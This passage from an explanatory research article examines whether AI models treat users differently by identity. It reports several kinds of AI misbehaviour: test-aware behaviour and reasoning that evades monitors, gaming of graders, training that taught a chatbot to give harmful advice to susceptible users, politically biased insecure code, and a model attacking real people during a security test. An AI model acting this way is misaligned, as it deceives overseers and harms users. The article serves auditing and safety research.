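The twins' results moved in the same direction but by less, so both the employer and the name seem to matter. Fame alone probably doesn't matter, because when the researchers repeated the dilemmas with reasoning switched off, Claude's confidence with the celebrities was within a quarter of a point of its confidence with ordinary people.

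### A few people, much larger shifts

The largest overall shift was for Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic. With her identity, Claude's confidence in its own choices fell by 5.0 points, and the share of trials in which it reasoned rose by 25 percentage points. When all 280 identities are ranked by average size of shift, safety researchers hold the top five places and eight of the top ten.

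Zhong and colleagues stress that these effects are a model's reactions to names it learned from its training data. The effects are not evidence about the conduct, views or trustworthiness of the people named, and the researchers found no sign that anyone had sought different treatment.

Some of each person's shift is luck, because it comes from only about 100 answers. For ordinary people, the standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) of the model's confidence was 0.44 points from lasting differences between users and 0.45 points from sampling. Independent sources of spread combine through their squares, so the total is

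√(0.44² + 0.45²) = 0.63 points.

The 5.0-point fall for Askell is nearly eight times as large, so chance can't explain it, even though it is the most extreme of 280 cases.

The results on suspicion are noisier. The same calculation gives a typical spread of 3.0 points. Claude was 11 points less suspicious of Askell's borderline requests when they came with her published e-mail address, but only 3.3 points less when they came with an address the researchers constructed from her name and employer. The smaller difference is about what ordinary users show by chance. Claude was 14 points more suspicious of Emily Bender, a linguist, and gave her substantive help 13 points less often. Those differences are harder to attribute to chance, although on average Claude refused well-known AI figures outright about as often as ordinary people.

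Most of the shifts were fairly uniform across questions. A grader that takes a tenth of a point off every answer still ranks the answers in the same order, and the order is what matters when developers use its scores to choose between them. But after the researchers adjusted for overall severity, 28 of the 100 graded answers ranked detectably higher or lower for well-known AI figures than for ordinary people.

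These averages probably overstate the effect on a typical request, because Zhong and colleagues ran a small pilot, kept the tasks that showed an effect, and chose two models in which the effects were among the largest. The tasks they dropped mostly had clear right answers.

Three of the four tasks also measure what the model reports about itself or another answer, rather than what it does. The researchers asked 21 follow-up questions about the dilemmas, including how likely the model was to change its mind under pressure, and the answers to 15 differed significantly, generally showing more hesitation. But they didn't test whether Claude would hand out the voucher, so we don't know which level of confidence is closer to the truth. If Claude is overconfident with everyone, the well-known researchers are getting the more accurate answer.

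### Does the effect depend on reasoning?

Claude might work out in its reasoning that an expert is asking and decide to be more careful. To test this, Zhong and colleagues repeated the dilemmas with reasoning switched off. They also ran a version with 32 invented employees of leading AI companies, whose notes said that they tested AI models for bad behaviour. The table shows the change in Claude's confidence, in percentage points:

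| User | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Well-known AI figures, constructed address | −1.34 | −1.07 |
| Well-known AI figures, published address | −1.52 | −1.26 |
| Askell, constructed address | −5.49 | −5.02 |
| Askell, published address | −4.53 | −4.84 |
| Invented employees who test models | −3.82 | −1.70 |

The effect of a stated job fell by more than half, which suggests that much of it depends on reasoning. The effect of a recognised name hardly depended on reasoning. The table also shows Askell's result at about 5 points four times, so it is much less likely to have been a fluke.

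A job description alone had a larger average effect than being a well-known AI figure. That suggests Claude adjusts to an audience that knows how unreliable a model's statements about itself can be, as a careful human expert might. But this can't be the whole explanation for Askell, because her effect was about three times that of the job description when Claude answered without reasoning.

### The reasoning rarely mentions the user

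Claude almost never wrote anything in its reasoning like "this is a safety researcher, so I should hedge", which would let a person or program reading it catch the adjustment. Zhong and colleagues had another model check Claude's reasoning in 14,066 trials, mostly ones involving the people with the largest and smallest shifts. The reasoning mentioned who the user was in 0.84% of these trials and the possibility of a test in 1.5%.

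Older models mentioned the user in their reasoning far more often than most newer models. In a comparison that used Askell's identity, GLM-4.6, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, did so 64% of the time and Claude Opus 4.5 did so 30% of the time. The latest GPT and Claude models did so less than 3% of the time. Gemini 3.5 Flash was the exception among recent models, at 63%. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 mentioned the user in less than 2% of cases, but their answers still changed significantly.

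Some of this decline may not be real. For Claude Sonnet and some other models, the researchers could read only a summary of the reasoning, which may leave out a passing remark about the user. They also counted trials without any reasoning as trials that didn't mention the user, so a model that reasons less often will appear to mention the user less. Whatever the cause, someone monitoring the available reasoning of these newer models would miss nearly all of the effect.

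### Other models react to other names

Zhong and colleagues tested 24 models from six families with five identities: Askell, two invented Anthropic employees and two ordinary people. Instead of Claude Code, they used a plain system prompt that named the user. When the user was Askell, confidence fell in 22 models, significantly in 16. Grades fell in 21 or 22 models, depending on how the researchers presented the answer, and significantly in 12 or 13. No model shifted significantly in the opposite direction. An Anthropic address with an invented name also affected many models, but less strongly and less consistently. Newer models didn't show reliably larger or smaller shifts than older ones.

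The researchers then ran all 280 identities on GLM-5.2. Its average fall in confidence for well-known AI figures was almost the same as Claude's, at 1.4 to 1.6 points, and identities connected with AI safety again took eight of the top ten places. But Askell ranked only 45th, while Yudkowsky ranked first, with an average shift 3.4 times the typical spread among ordinary people.

Angel Diaz, an invented person, came second. He was an affiliation twin with an address at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and had ranked only 37th on Claude. GLM-5.2 can't have recognised him, so his shift must come from the employer, the particular combination of name and address, or luck. A single place in these rankings therefore means little unless the shift is as large and as often repeated as Askell's on Claude.

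GLM-5.2's results also mean that the 24-model comparison could have missed larger effects, because it tested only one famous person and the researchers had picked her for her effect on Claude.

### Can better instructions make the grades equal?

A grader's score should depend on the answer it is grading, so the grading task is the easiest to try to fix. The original prompt attributed the answer to Claude. Attributing it to GPT or to "an AI model" instead narrowed the gap between Askell and ordinary users but didn't close it, so some of the extra harshness may appear only when Claude judges its own work. Telling Claude to be objective also narrowed the gap without closing it.

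Detailed scoring rules, called rubrics, closed the gap only in some cases. The gap remained with the rubrics from two widely used sets of grading prompts, MT-Bench and UltraFeedback, but closed with those from a third, Prometheus. Of four long rubrics written by other models, the three shorter ones closed the gap and the longest did not, so adding more detail isn't a reliable fix. Even where the gap seemed to close, a remaining difference may have gone undetected, because the original gap for well-known AI figures was only about 1% of the scale.

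### Code for Tibet

The security company CrowdStrike tested whether the quality of a model's work depends on the organisation it is for. In CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the researchers gave DeepSeek-R1 50 coding tasks from areas such as databases and cryptography. They began each system prompt with "You are a helpful assistant that generates code" and added a phrase such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". With 121 versions of the prompt (one with no added phrase) and five runs of each, this made 30,250 requests:

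121 × 50 × 5 = 30,250.

The phrases were irrelevant to the tasks. Without them, 19% of the programs were vulnerable to attack, compared with 27.2% when the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike describes this 43% increase as "almost 50%". The company also found significantly less secure code when prompts mentioned Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China.

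DeepSeek-R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong 45% of the time, while the Western models almost never refused. DeepSeek publishes the model, so CrowdStrike could run it without the filters of DeepSeek's own app and read its reasoning. The reasoning sometimes identified Falun Gong as a sensitive group and still included a detailed plan for the program, but the reply was only a refusal. In these refusals, the source cue appeared in the reasoning, unlike in most of Claude's trials. CrowdStrike doesn't report whether the reasoning also mentioned the group when the model wrote flawed code.

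The evidence on flawed code is weaker than the evidence on refusals, which are easy to count. Each version of the prompt produced 250 programs, of which 68 were vulnerable with the Tibet phrase and about 48 with no phrase. If the programs were independent, chance would produce a gap that large about 3% of the time, and CrowdStrike had 120 phrases to choose its example from.

CrowdStrike also used a language model to judge whether the code was vulnerable. On 85 programs that a person had checked, the judge was right 91% of the time. At that rate it would get about 22 of every 250 programs wrong, roughly as many as the 20 extra flaws in the Tibet result. Such errors would mostly cancel out if the judge made them equally often with and without the phrase. But CrowdStrike doesn't say whether the judge could see the phrase, and a program written for a Tibetan organisation may mention Tibet in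 its comments, so the judge could have been reacting to the source cue itself.

Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspects that CrowdStrike picked its most striking cases, because it published no rates for most of the phrases. CrowdStrike sells protection against insecure software, and its report ends with an offer to try its product. This commercial interest is a reason to want the full figures, though it doesn't make the result wrong.

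The company had given the *Washington Post* slightly different numbers earlier, in September 2025. The rate for ordinary requests was then about 23%, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek outputs weaker code on Falun Gong, Tibet, and Taiwan queries*, and the rate for Islamic State projects was 42.1%, according to Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*. Many governments besides China's condemn the Islamic State, so that result, if it holds, may reflect a reaction to disliked groups in general and not only to Chinese politics.

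### Attempts to repeat the result

A researcher posting as gersonkroiz, in *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, describes four attempts to find the effect in the same model. They compared two of CrowdStrike's phrases with a control, and they found no noticeable difference in any of these tests:

- an AI judge that scored the code from 1 to 5, as CrowdStrike's had
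- an AI judge that answered a yes-or-no question about one specific flaw
- ordinary programming problems, to see whether the model became less capable
- 282 tasks from an existing security test, which a conventional program checks for flaws without any AI judge.

The model also kept working for a company that promoted Falun Gong, and refused only when the prompt linked the company to a "Falun Gong terrorist group".

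This failure weakens CrowdStrike's claim but doesn't refute it. The first test had only 100 programs per phrase, so at CrowdStrike's rates about 19 would be flawed without the phrase and 27 with it, a difference that chance could easily hide. The judge in that test also rated about 85% of the programs vulnerable without a phrase, compared with CrowdStrike's 19%, so the two groups used very different tasks or standards. The 282 tasks are a better test because they don't use the AI judge, but they might also miss a small effect.

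Studies of newer models have looked for similar effects without using CrowdStrike's phrases. Eren, Barron and colleagues (2026), in *Identity or Prompt Noise?*, analysed 30.7 million short programs from seven open models. They told the models to take on a gender, an occupation or one of 112 nationalities, and tested whether the programs worked. They then shuffled the results among the identities within each task 1,000 times to find out how much variation to expect by chance.

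Before this correction, code style seemed to vary most by country. Afterwards, the typical variation between countries matched what shuffling produced (a ratio of 1.00), though small differences between occupations remained. But the identity belonged to the model, not the user, and the researchers didn't measure security.

*When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026) varied the description of the user and counted security flaws in the code that models wrote. It reports 916 flaws, nearly all minor, in 16,117 programs by GPT-OSS-120B. The number per type of user ranged from 34 to 71, with 48 for a user without a description. Counts near 48 vary by about 7 through chance alone, which can explain most of that range. The study found no systematic pattern for this model or for Gemini 2.5, but its descriptions were demographic and did not cover politically sensitive organisations.

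### Countries and AI agents

A user's identity may affect whether a model refuses a request more than it affects the quality of the code the model writes. In *PowerBench*, Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026) asked 12 American and 12 Chinese models for help with gaining power or taking it from somebody else, in settings from office politics to diplomacy. The system prompt gave the user's country, and the request gave the nationality of the person or group that stood to lose power.

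When Martorell and colleagues swapped the American and Chinese sides, the refusal rate changed by at most 1.7 percentage points. Both American and Chinese models were slightly more willing to help others take power from Americans than to help Americans take power from others. When the researchers separated the two countries' roles, they found that most of this bias came from weaker protection for American targets, and only part of it from who was asking.

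Telling the models that the user was an AI agent had a larger effect. It roughly doubled the odds of refusal for requests that would shift power, and raised the odds by 43% for other requests that models tend to refuse. The researchers had switched reasoning off, so these models, like Claude in the dilemma test, didn't need written reasoning to treat users differently.

### Where could the differences come from?

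Nobody has shown why a model reacts to Askell's name or to Tibet. Zhong and colleagues think the effect they found is almost certainly an accident of training, since a company has little reason to teach its model to be less confident with particular researchers. The formula for the ideal prediction suggests one way it could happen. If the training data contains many conversations in which safety researchers question AI models and get unusually hedged answers, a model that recognises such a researcher would predict a hedged answer. This is a guess, and it doesn't explain why Claude reacts most to Askell and GLM-5.2 reacts most to Yudkowsky.

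CrowdStrike also presents its explanation as a conjecture. Chinese law requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and DeepSeek may have trained its model to comply. The model could then have learned to associate words like "Uyghurs" with something bad, and so behaved badly in general when they appeared in a prompt. CrowdStrike compares this to *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model to misbehave in one narrow area makes it misbehave in others.

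Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors* reports other possible explanations from experts consulted by the *Washington Post*. The model might sabotage the code under government orders, or its training data might be uneven. If the training data contained worse code connected with Tibet, a model that had learned to predict that code well would write worse code for Tibet even without any political training.

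Two findings count against uneven data as the explanation, though neither is decisive. CrowdStrike also tested a smaller model that DeepSeek had made by training Meta's Llama on R1's answers, and found similar and often stronger biases. Llama had learned from different general text, so the biases probably came from R1's answers. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, asked seven models to choose between countries in paired scenarios, before and after *post-training*, the later stages that turn a text predictor into a chatbot. They found that the biases came from post-training, and that for six of the seven models the shift favoured the developer's own country or region.

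Bladon and Bent measured preferences between countries, which don't necessarily affect the quality of code. The biases in *PowerBench* also didn't follow the developer's country, so a model's preferences when choosing between countries may not affect how it treats users' requests. Running CrowdStrike's tasks on a model before and after post-training would test the explanations more directly. If the extra flaws appeared only after post-training, uneven general text would be an unlikely cause.

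## When is it a fault for a model to act on who is asking?

A model is at fault when the asker's identity changes a part of the answer that should be the same for everybody. The fault is worse if the model only guessed the identity, if the asker can't tell that the answer changed, or if the change harms them. A model can still treat people differently in many other ways, and it would be a poor assistant if it never did.

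A child and a doctor who both ask how a vaccine works need different explanations. Facts about the asker can also change the correct answer. The safe dose of a painkiller, for example, depends on the age of the person taking it.

Companies also have reason to give some customers more access than others. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products built on the same model. Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for the less restricted Mythos through a verification programme. The previous version, Mythos 5.1, was also open only to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). This use of identity is fairly easy to defend because Anthropic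 publishes the rule and decides on access before the conversation starts, so the model doesn't have to infer who is asking.

### Four tests

Four questions help to separate a reasonable adjustment from a fault:

- Does the task have one right answer, whoever asks?
- Did somebody verify the identity, or did the model infer it?
- Can the asker tell that the answer changed?
- Does the change harm the asker?

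If a question has only one right answer and a model gives two people different answers, at least one answer is wrong. A matched swap can show this even when nobody knows which answer is right. The right answer may depend on some facts about the asker, such as where they live if they ask about a government benefit, but not on their dialect.

Verification matters because anyone can type a false claim. Suppose 90% of genuine security researchers mention their job when they ask for attack code, and 90% of criminals claim the same job because they have heard it works. The claim then doesn't help the model tell the two groups apart. If a verification programme admits 90% of genuine applicants and 1% of impostors, admission multiplies the odds that an applicant is genuine by 90.

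Guesses about ordinary traits are uncertain too. After six turns, Chen and colleagues' chatbot was right about real users' traits 78% of the time. Whether a model should act on such a guess depends on the cost of a mistake. If the guess is right with probability *p*, and acting on it brings a gain *G* when it is right and a loss *L* when it is wrong, acting on it helps on average only if

*p* × *G* > (1 − *p*) × *L*.

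With *p* = 0.78, acting on a guess helps on average only if the loss from a wrong guess is less than 0.78/0.22, or about 3.5, times the gain from a right one. Adding an emoji for someone who turns out to dislike them does far less harm than this limit allows, but wrongly telling a patient to stay at home because they sound like a worrier probably exceeds it. Even when a guess helps on average, the mistakes fall on people who are unlike others in their group, as they did with the hospitals.

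Disclosure lets people correct a mistake. Someone who knows that the model has simplified an answer can ask for the full version. But disclosure doesn't make unfair treatment fair. DeepSeek-R1's refusal to write code for Falun Gong was discrimination, even though the customer could see the refusal and go elsewhere.

The question about harm needs two qualifications. A company may have to disappoint one person to protect others, as when its model refuses to help with a cyberattack. And harm means damage to the asker's interests. Their satisfaction with the answer may not reflect that damage, since people often like flattery.

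### Tone, medical advice and code

The table applies the four questions to three cases:

| | Tone of an explanation | Advice on whether to see a doctor | Security of code |
|---|---|---|---|
| One right answer? | No | Usually, given the patient's condition | Yes, the code should be secure |
| How does the model know who is asking? | Often a guess from the wording | Often a guess from the wording | The prompt names the organisation, but nobody has checked |
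| Can the asker notice? | Usually | Rarely | Rarely |
| Possible harm | Usually small | Serious | Serious |

Adjusting the tone to suit the user is normally fine, although the model is often guessing who the user is. It becomes a fault when a simpler answer leaves out something important, or when the model talks down to people, as Claude 3 Opus did to users who described themselves as less educated.

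An explicit label can also mislead a model about the right tone. In an informal experiment, DeepSeek V4 Pro's system prompt stated that its users were young children. One user described disagreements with his wife about investments and the effect of her maternity leave on their income. The model's reasoning identified these as adult concerns, but it kept explaining them in children's language.

A patient's age or pregnancy can rightly change medical advice. Extra white space in a message is irrelevant, but it changed some models' advice on whether patients could stay at home. Patients see only one answer, so they can't check whether the spacing changed it.

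Code security is the clearest of the three cases, because every customer needs code that attackers can't break into. If CrowdStrike's disputed figures are right, DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code for a Tibetan organisation without warning it. This is more dangerous than a refusal, because the customer may install the insecure program.

Transluce's finding that Claude is slightly less confident with well-known AI researchers is harder to judge. The chance that Claude will act in a certain way doesn't depend on who asks about it, so Claude's estimate shouldn't either, and the asker can't see the adjustment. But such a small difference is unlikely to hurt anyone.

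### When the asker is testing the model

Developers and governments use safety tests to help decide whether to release a model. If the model recognises that a tester is asking and changes its behaviour, the results show how it treats testers but may not show how it treats anyone else. This misleads the testers, but the harm can fall on everyone who later relies on the model.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests leading models before release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several properties that let people oversee these systems are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they expected. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether someone was evaluating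 it, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its thoughts.

Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the level of American models within a few months, according to *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026).

A model can consider the possibility of a test without believing it or acting on it, so the 96% doesn't measure reliance. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines a figure published by Anthropic that comes closer to measuring it. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal state reviews each test conversation, and a judge scores the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model's awareness of a test was connected to a concrete choice it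 made. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of conversations scored that high, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5.

cheema objects that Anthropic reports neither the direction of the effect nor its size. A model that checked its arithmetic more carefully because it suspected a test could score as high as one that held back from sabotage for the same reason. Only the second would make the test results misleadingly reassuring.

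Counting written remarks about tests may also become less useful. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote down no working when it solved maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. A model that can reason this much without writing could probably also work out who is asking without mentioning it. OpenAI found that its AI agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they were told about a monitor.

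An analysis of 32,000 responses from six models, posted online in 2026, supports the same conclusion. Whether a prompt resembled a test or ordinary use predicted changes in the models' refusal rates more reliably than whether their reasoning mentioned a test. When the researcher inserted test-like clauses, no single clause had a statistically significant effect after correction for the number of comparisons, but the combined results were compatible with small effects adding up. These are correlations in behaviour, and the researcher didn't examine the models' activations.

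The evidence of cause and effect is better for models from 2025. Hobbhahn's talk on safety testing, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, describes an experiment in which covert misbehaviour became more common when researchers removed passages showing awareness of a test from models' written reasoning, and less common when they inserted such passages into reasoning that had none. Anthropic also used steering to suppress features linked to fake or suspicious content in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the model then mentioned tests less and misbehaved more. The steering result is less conclusive by itself, because suppressing those features may have changed other things too.

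Training can strengthen the habit without anyone intending it. Hobbhahn reports that the rate of stated test awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% between an early and a late stage of one training run.

A model can also mistake real people for part of a test. During an AISI security test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code by attacking real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people, so a mistaken belief about the test can't fully explain its behaviour.

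Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this is due to improved training or to the models' awareness of being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

### Tests with invented names

Test designers often invent people and companies, which avoids involving real ones, but such tests can miss behaviour that depends on a real name. For example, Claude's large shift for Amanda Askell would not have appeared in a study that used only invented Anthropic employees.

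Using real names solves only part of the problem. If a model treats one in 10,000 well-known people badly, a test with 280 well-known people chosen at random has less than a 3% chance of including anyone the model treats that way. Testers therefore need some idea of which people or organisations to try.

Testers also have to make the scenario plausible to the model, whose information may be out of date. Hobbhahn recalls a test in which a model from OpenAI's o4-mini series rejected what the scenario said about its successor, on the grounds that the next model had to be GPT-5. The testers had to rewrite the scenario until the model accepted it as plausible.

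### Learning which users to exploit

Training can teach a model to treat susceptible people worse even if nobody wants it to. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the chatbot acted as a therapist, while another language model played users with problems such as gambling or drinking and rated the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10. The researchers trained the chatbot on the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as good examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as bad ones, then repeated the process.

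Some of the simulated users gave the chatbot high ratings when it encouraged their habit. The chatbot received notes suggesting that these users were gullible or depended on it too much. Even when they made up only 2% of all users, the chatbot learned to encourage their habit while still giving the others appropriate advice.

A simple calculation shows why so few users are enough. Suppose that 2% of users are susceptible, and that encouragement scores one point more than honest advice with them and one point less with everyone else. Compared with giving everyone honest advice, encouraging everyone would lower the chatbot's average score per conversation by 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96 points, while encouraging only the susceptible users would raise it by 0.02 points. However small the group, encouraging only its members scores higher than giving everyone honest advice, provided that the chatbot can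 recognise them.

The cue doesn't have to be related to susceptibility. In further experiments, half of the users were susceptible. In one, the notes differed only in saying that susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue. The chatbot learned to target users who liked red, and did so faster than when the notes hinted at gullibility, perhaps because such descriptions made it more careful at first. In another, neither the notes nor the opening messages indicated who was susceptible, so the chatbot had to judge from the rest of the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with the others.

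Standard tests didn't detect the problem. After training with 2% susceptible users, the chatbot scored about the same as before on tests of sycophancy and toxicity, which don't contain the cues that triggered the behaviour. When the researchers let the chatbot reason before answering, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

Williams and colleagues also tried having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in a setting where the chatbot booked travel and tickets, it learned to talk customers out of booking instead of lying about failed bookings.

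These users were simulated, so the experiment shows what such training can produce, not how often it happens in real products. Later findings support parts of the mechanism. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that user profiles made chatbots agree inappropriately more often, though not specifically with susceptible people. Hobbhahn describes a later model that reasoned during training about what its grader rewarded and searched its files for the script that would score it. Neither finding shows a released chatbot exploiting susceptible users, but they suggest that models learn about whoever rewards them.

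### Harmless habit or warning sign?

On one reading, there is little to worry about. Most of the average effects measured so far are small, and some resemble what a considerate person would do, such as hedging more with an expert. Chance and accidents of training could explain much of the rest.

On the other reading, what models are able to do matters more than the size of today's effects. Models can recognise some people from a single text, and Williams and colleagues showed that training can make a model behave harmfully in response to almost any cue. A model could therefore treat a few selected people much worse without noticeably changing the average. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, warns that a deceptive system able to recognise tests could appear harmless during them and behave differently after release.

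Swapping real names in otherwise identical prompts, on tasks with real consequences, would help decide between the two readings. The harmless reading would gain support if the quality of code and medical advice varied no more between people than between reruns of the same prompt. It would gain more if good behaviour continued after researchers suppressed a model's awareness of being tested. Anthropic already asks for this consistency in its published principles for Claude, and the same experiment could help settle its disagreement with AISI about the newer models.

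There would be more reason to believe the more worrying interpretation if a model's answers to new questions kept seriously harming particular people, especially if the harm disappeared whenever the model detected signs of a test. Clinicians or a conventional program would have to score the answers without access to the name. The experiments on the 2025 models already show that removing signs of a test increases some misbehaviour, but they did not examine how models treat particular people.

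## How can a hidden dependence on the source be detected?

A matched swap, which changes only the source cue, is the most direct way to detect a dependence on the source. But the auditor has to know which cue to swap, and some cues are hard to isolate. A good audit therefore combines several tests to check whether the training data contained a shortcut and whether the model learned it.

| Step | What it needs | What it shows | How it can mislead |
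|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Predict the label from the source alone | The source and label of each example | How high a model could score without using the content | The model may ignore the source |
| 2. Predict the source with the content masked | Inputs labelled by source | Whether the inputs reveal their source | Some content may survive the masking |
| 3. Test on held-out sources | Data from sources outside the training set | Whether performance carries over | Sources also differ in patients, labels and difficulty |
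| 4. Train on equal and unequal label rates | The training data and the means to retrain | Whether a link between source and label changes what a model learns | It tests new versions of the model, not the one in use |
| 5. Matched swap | A way to change only the cue | Whether the output depends on that cue | The dependence may be on a cue that nobody swapped |
| 6. Probe and steer | Access to the model's activations | Whether changing the model's representation of the source changes its output | Steering can produce activations that no real input would |

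### Tests that start from the data

In step 1, the auditor predicts each label only from how common it is at the input's source. This rule had an AUC of 0.861 on the pneumonia X-rays. When there are many small sources, the auditor should calculate the label rates on one part of the data and test the rule on another. Otherwise, a worker who wrote three examples, all with the same label, will look perfectly predictable.

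For step 2, *Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms* (Erukude, Joshi and Shamir, 2024) describes a simple way to mask the content. Dhar and Shamir had earlier cut a 20-by-20-pixel square from a seemingly blank corner of each picture and trained a network on the squares alone. On Yale Faces B, a collection of portraits, the network identified the right person for about 88% of the squares, compared with 3.6% for guessing. On Kvasir, a set of images from endoscopic examinations, it chose the right category for 31%, compared with 12.5% for guessing. The networks predicted the label from these squares, so the traces in them were tied to the label and could serve as a shortcut.

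When images have no blank corner, Erukude and colleagues transform the whole picture, for example with a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of those around it. Such transforms affect the visible content and the faint background traces differently, so a network's accuracy on the transformed pictures can reveal the traces. This test is less conclusive than using a blank corner, because the transformed picture still contains some content.

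A drop in performance on a held-out-source test matters directly to a hospital, but it can have many causes. Glocker and colleagues showed how much the mix of patients matters by comparing racial groups, which can differ in age and illness just as hospitals' patients do. In one collection, among X-rays that did show something, their network wrongly gave the label "no finding" to 23% of those from Black patients and 20% of those from White patients. After they resampled the test set so that the groups had similar ages and disease rates, both figures were 20%. For fluid around the lungs, however, a gap remained after resampling, with the network detecting 72% of cases in Black patients and 78% in White patients.

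A weak model can also look robust because it has little accuracy to lose. Grisi and colleagues tested Prov-GigaPath, an encoder for whole slides, on prostate biopsies from sources that were not used to train its classifier. Its accuracy was only 54.8% before they tied the diagnosis to the medical centre in the training data. Doing so appeared to reduce its performance by 1.2%, but it lost 10.7% of its performance above chance.

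### Shortcut testing

The experiment with five sets of pneumonia patients showed that changing only the label rates changes what a network learns. Brown and colleagues went further with a method they call *shortcut testing*. They designed it for attributes such as age, which can be both a legitimate clue to disease and a shortcut. For fluid around the lungs, it worked as follows:

1. They gave the network a second prediction layer, which had to predict the patient's age from the same backbone.
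2. They varied how strongly the age layer influenced the backbone during training. A positive setting made the backbone keep more information about age, and a negative setting made it discard some. With 25 settings and five random starts for each, they trained 125 networks.
3. They froze each backbone and trained a probe to predict age from it.
4. They measured how much each network's error rates varied with age.
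5. They checked whether the networks that encoded age more strongly were also less fair.

If the network uses age as a shortcut, encoding more information about age should make its error rates more uneven, whereas varying the amount should have no systematic effect if the network encodes that information without using it.

The measure of unfairness uses two curves, one fitted to the true positive rate at each age and the other to the false positive rate. If *s* is the average steepness of the two curves, performance changes by a factor of about *e*^(10*s*) per decade of age. For example, *s* = 0.02 gives *e*^0.2 ≈ 1.22, a difference of 22%.

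Brown and colleagues repeated the test on data in which they had removed or widened the age gap between ill and healthy patients:

| Training data | Age gap | Correlation between the probe's error and unfairness |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | almost none | 0.12 (not significant) |
| Original | 3.1 years | −0.22 |
| Biased | 11.2 years | −0.67 |

A negative correlation means that networks were fairer when the probe recovered age from them less accurately. So the method found a strong shortcut where the researchers had planted one and none where they had removed the link. It also found a weak shortcut in the original data, where the age gap was small enough to overlook.

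The results were less clear for a skin disease classifier. Patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the others, the network encoded age strongly, and its performance varied with age. But the correlation was −0.18 and not significant, so Brown and colleagues reasonably concluded that a shortcut was probably not the main cause. Still, −0.18 is so close to the −0.22 that counted as evidence of a shortcut in the X-ray data that the test can't establish that the two cases differ.

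Shortcut testing also doesn't measure how much harm a shortcut does. The auditor has to train many networks, which takes a lot of compute, and the test works only if the settings in step 2 change the encoding substantially. Outsiders can't use it on a commercial chatbot, but they can run a matched swap.

### A matched swap from start to finish

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a coding assistant writes less secure programs for organisations in Tibet. This example uses the flaw rates CrowdStrike reported for DeepSeek-R1, which were 19% when the prompt had no added phrase and 27.2% when it had the Tibet phrase. The other numbers are invented.

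The auditor first chooses the cues. The test phrase is "for an industrial control system based in Tibet", and the neutral phrase names a place with no political significance. The neutral phrase is needed because comparing the test phrase with no phrase would mix the effect of mentioning Tibet with the effect of adding any text. A real audit would use several wordings of each phrase, because a particular wording can have its own effect. Weeber and colleagues, for example, used five names and five phrasings for each group.

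Everything except the source cue has to stay the same, which is hard to achieve. Zhong and colleagues fixed the version of Claude Code and the date it reported, but the test computers' Linux versions still varied slightly and appeared in the prompt. The scoring must also be blind, so the auditor should either use a conventional program to find the flaws or remove every mention of Tibet before a person or a model judges the code.

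The auditor then gives the assistant the same 500 tasks three times, twice with the neutral phrase and once with the Tibet phrase. Comparing the two neutral runs shows how much the results change by chance.

| Comparison with the first neutral run | Became flawed | Became secure | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second neutral run | 28 | 32 | −4 |
| Tibet phrase | 66 | 25 | +41 |

With the Tibet phrase, the verdict changed for 91 tasks. That sounds like a lot, but it changed for 60 tasks when the auditor merely repeated the neutral prompt. The direction of the changes is more informative. If the phrase had no effect, about as many programs would become flawed as become secure. The auditor can test this by dividing the net change by the square root of the number of changes:

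*z* = (66 − 25) / √(66 + 25) = 4.3

A *z* this far from zero would occur by chance about twice in 100,000 tests. For the second neutral run, *z* is −0.5, which is consistent with chance.

DeepSeek-R1 refused 45% of the requests for Falun Gong, and the tasks it accepted may have been easier or harder than the ones it refused. The auditor should therefore compare security only on tasks that the model completed with both phrases, and report the refusals separately.

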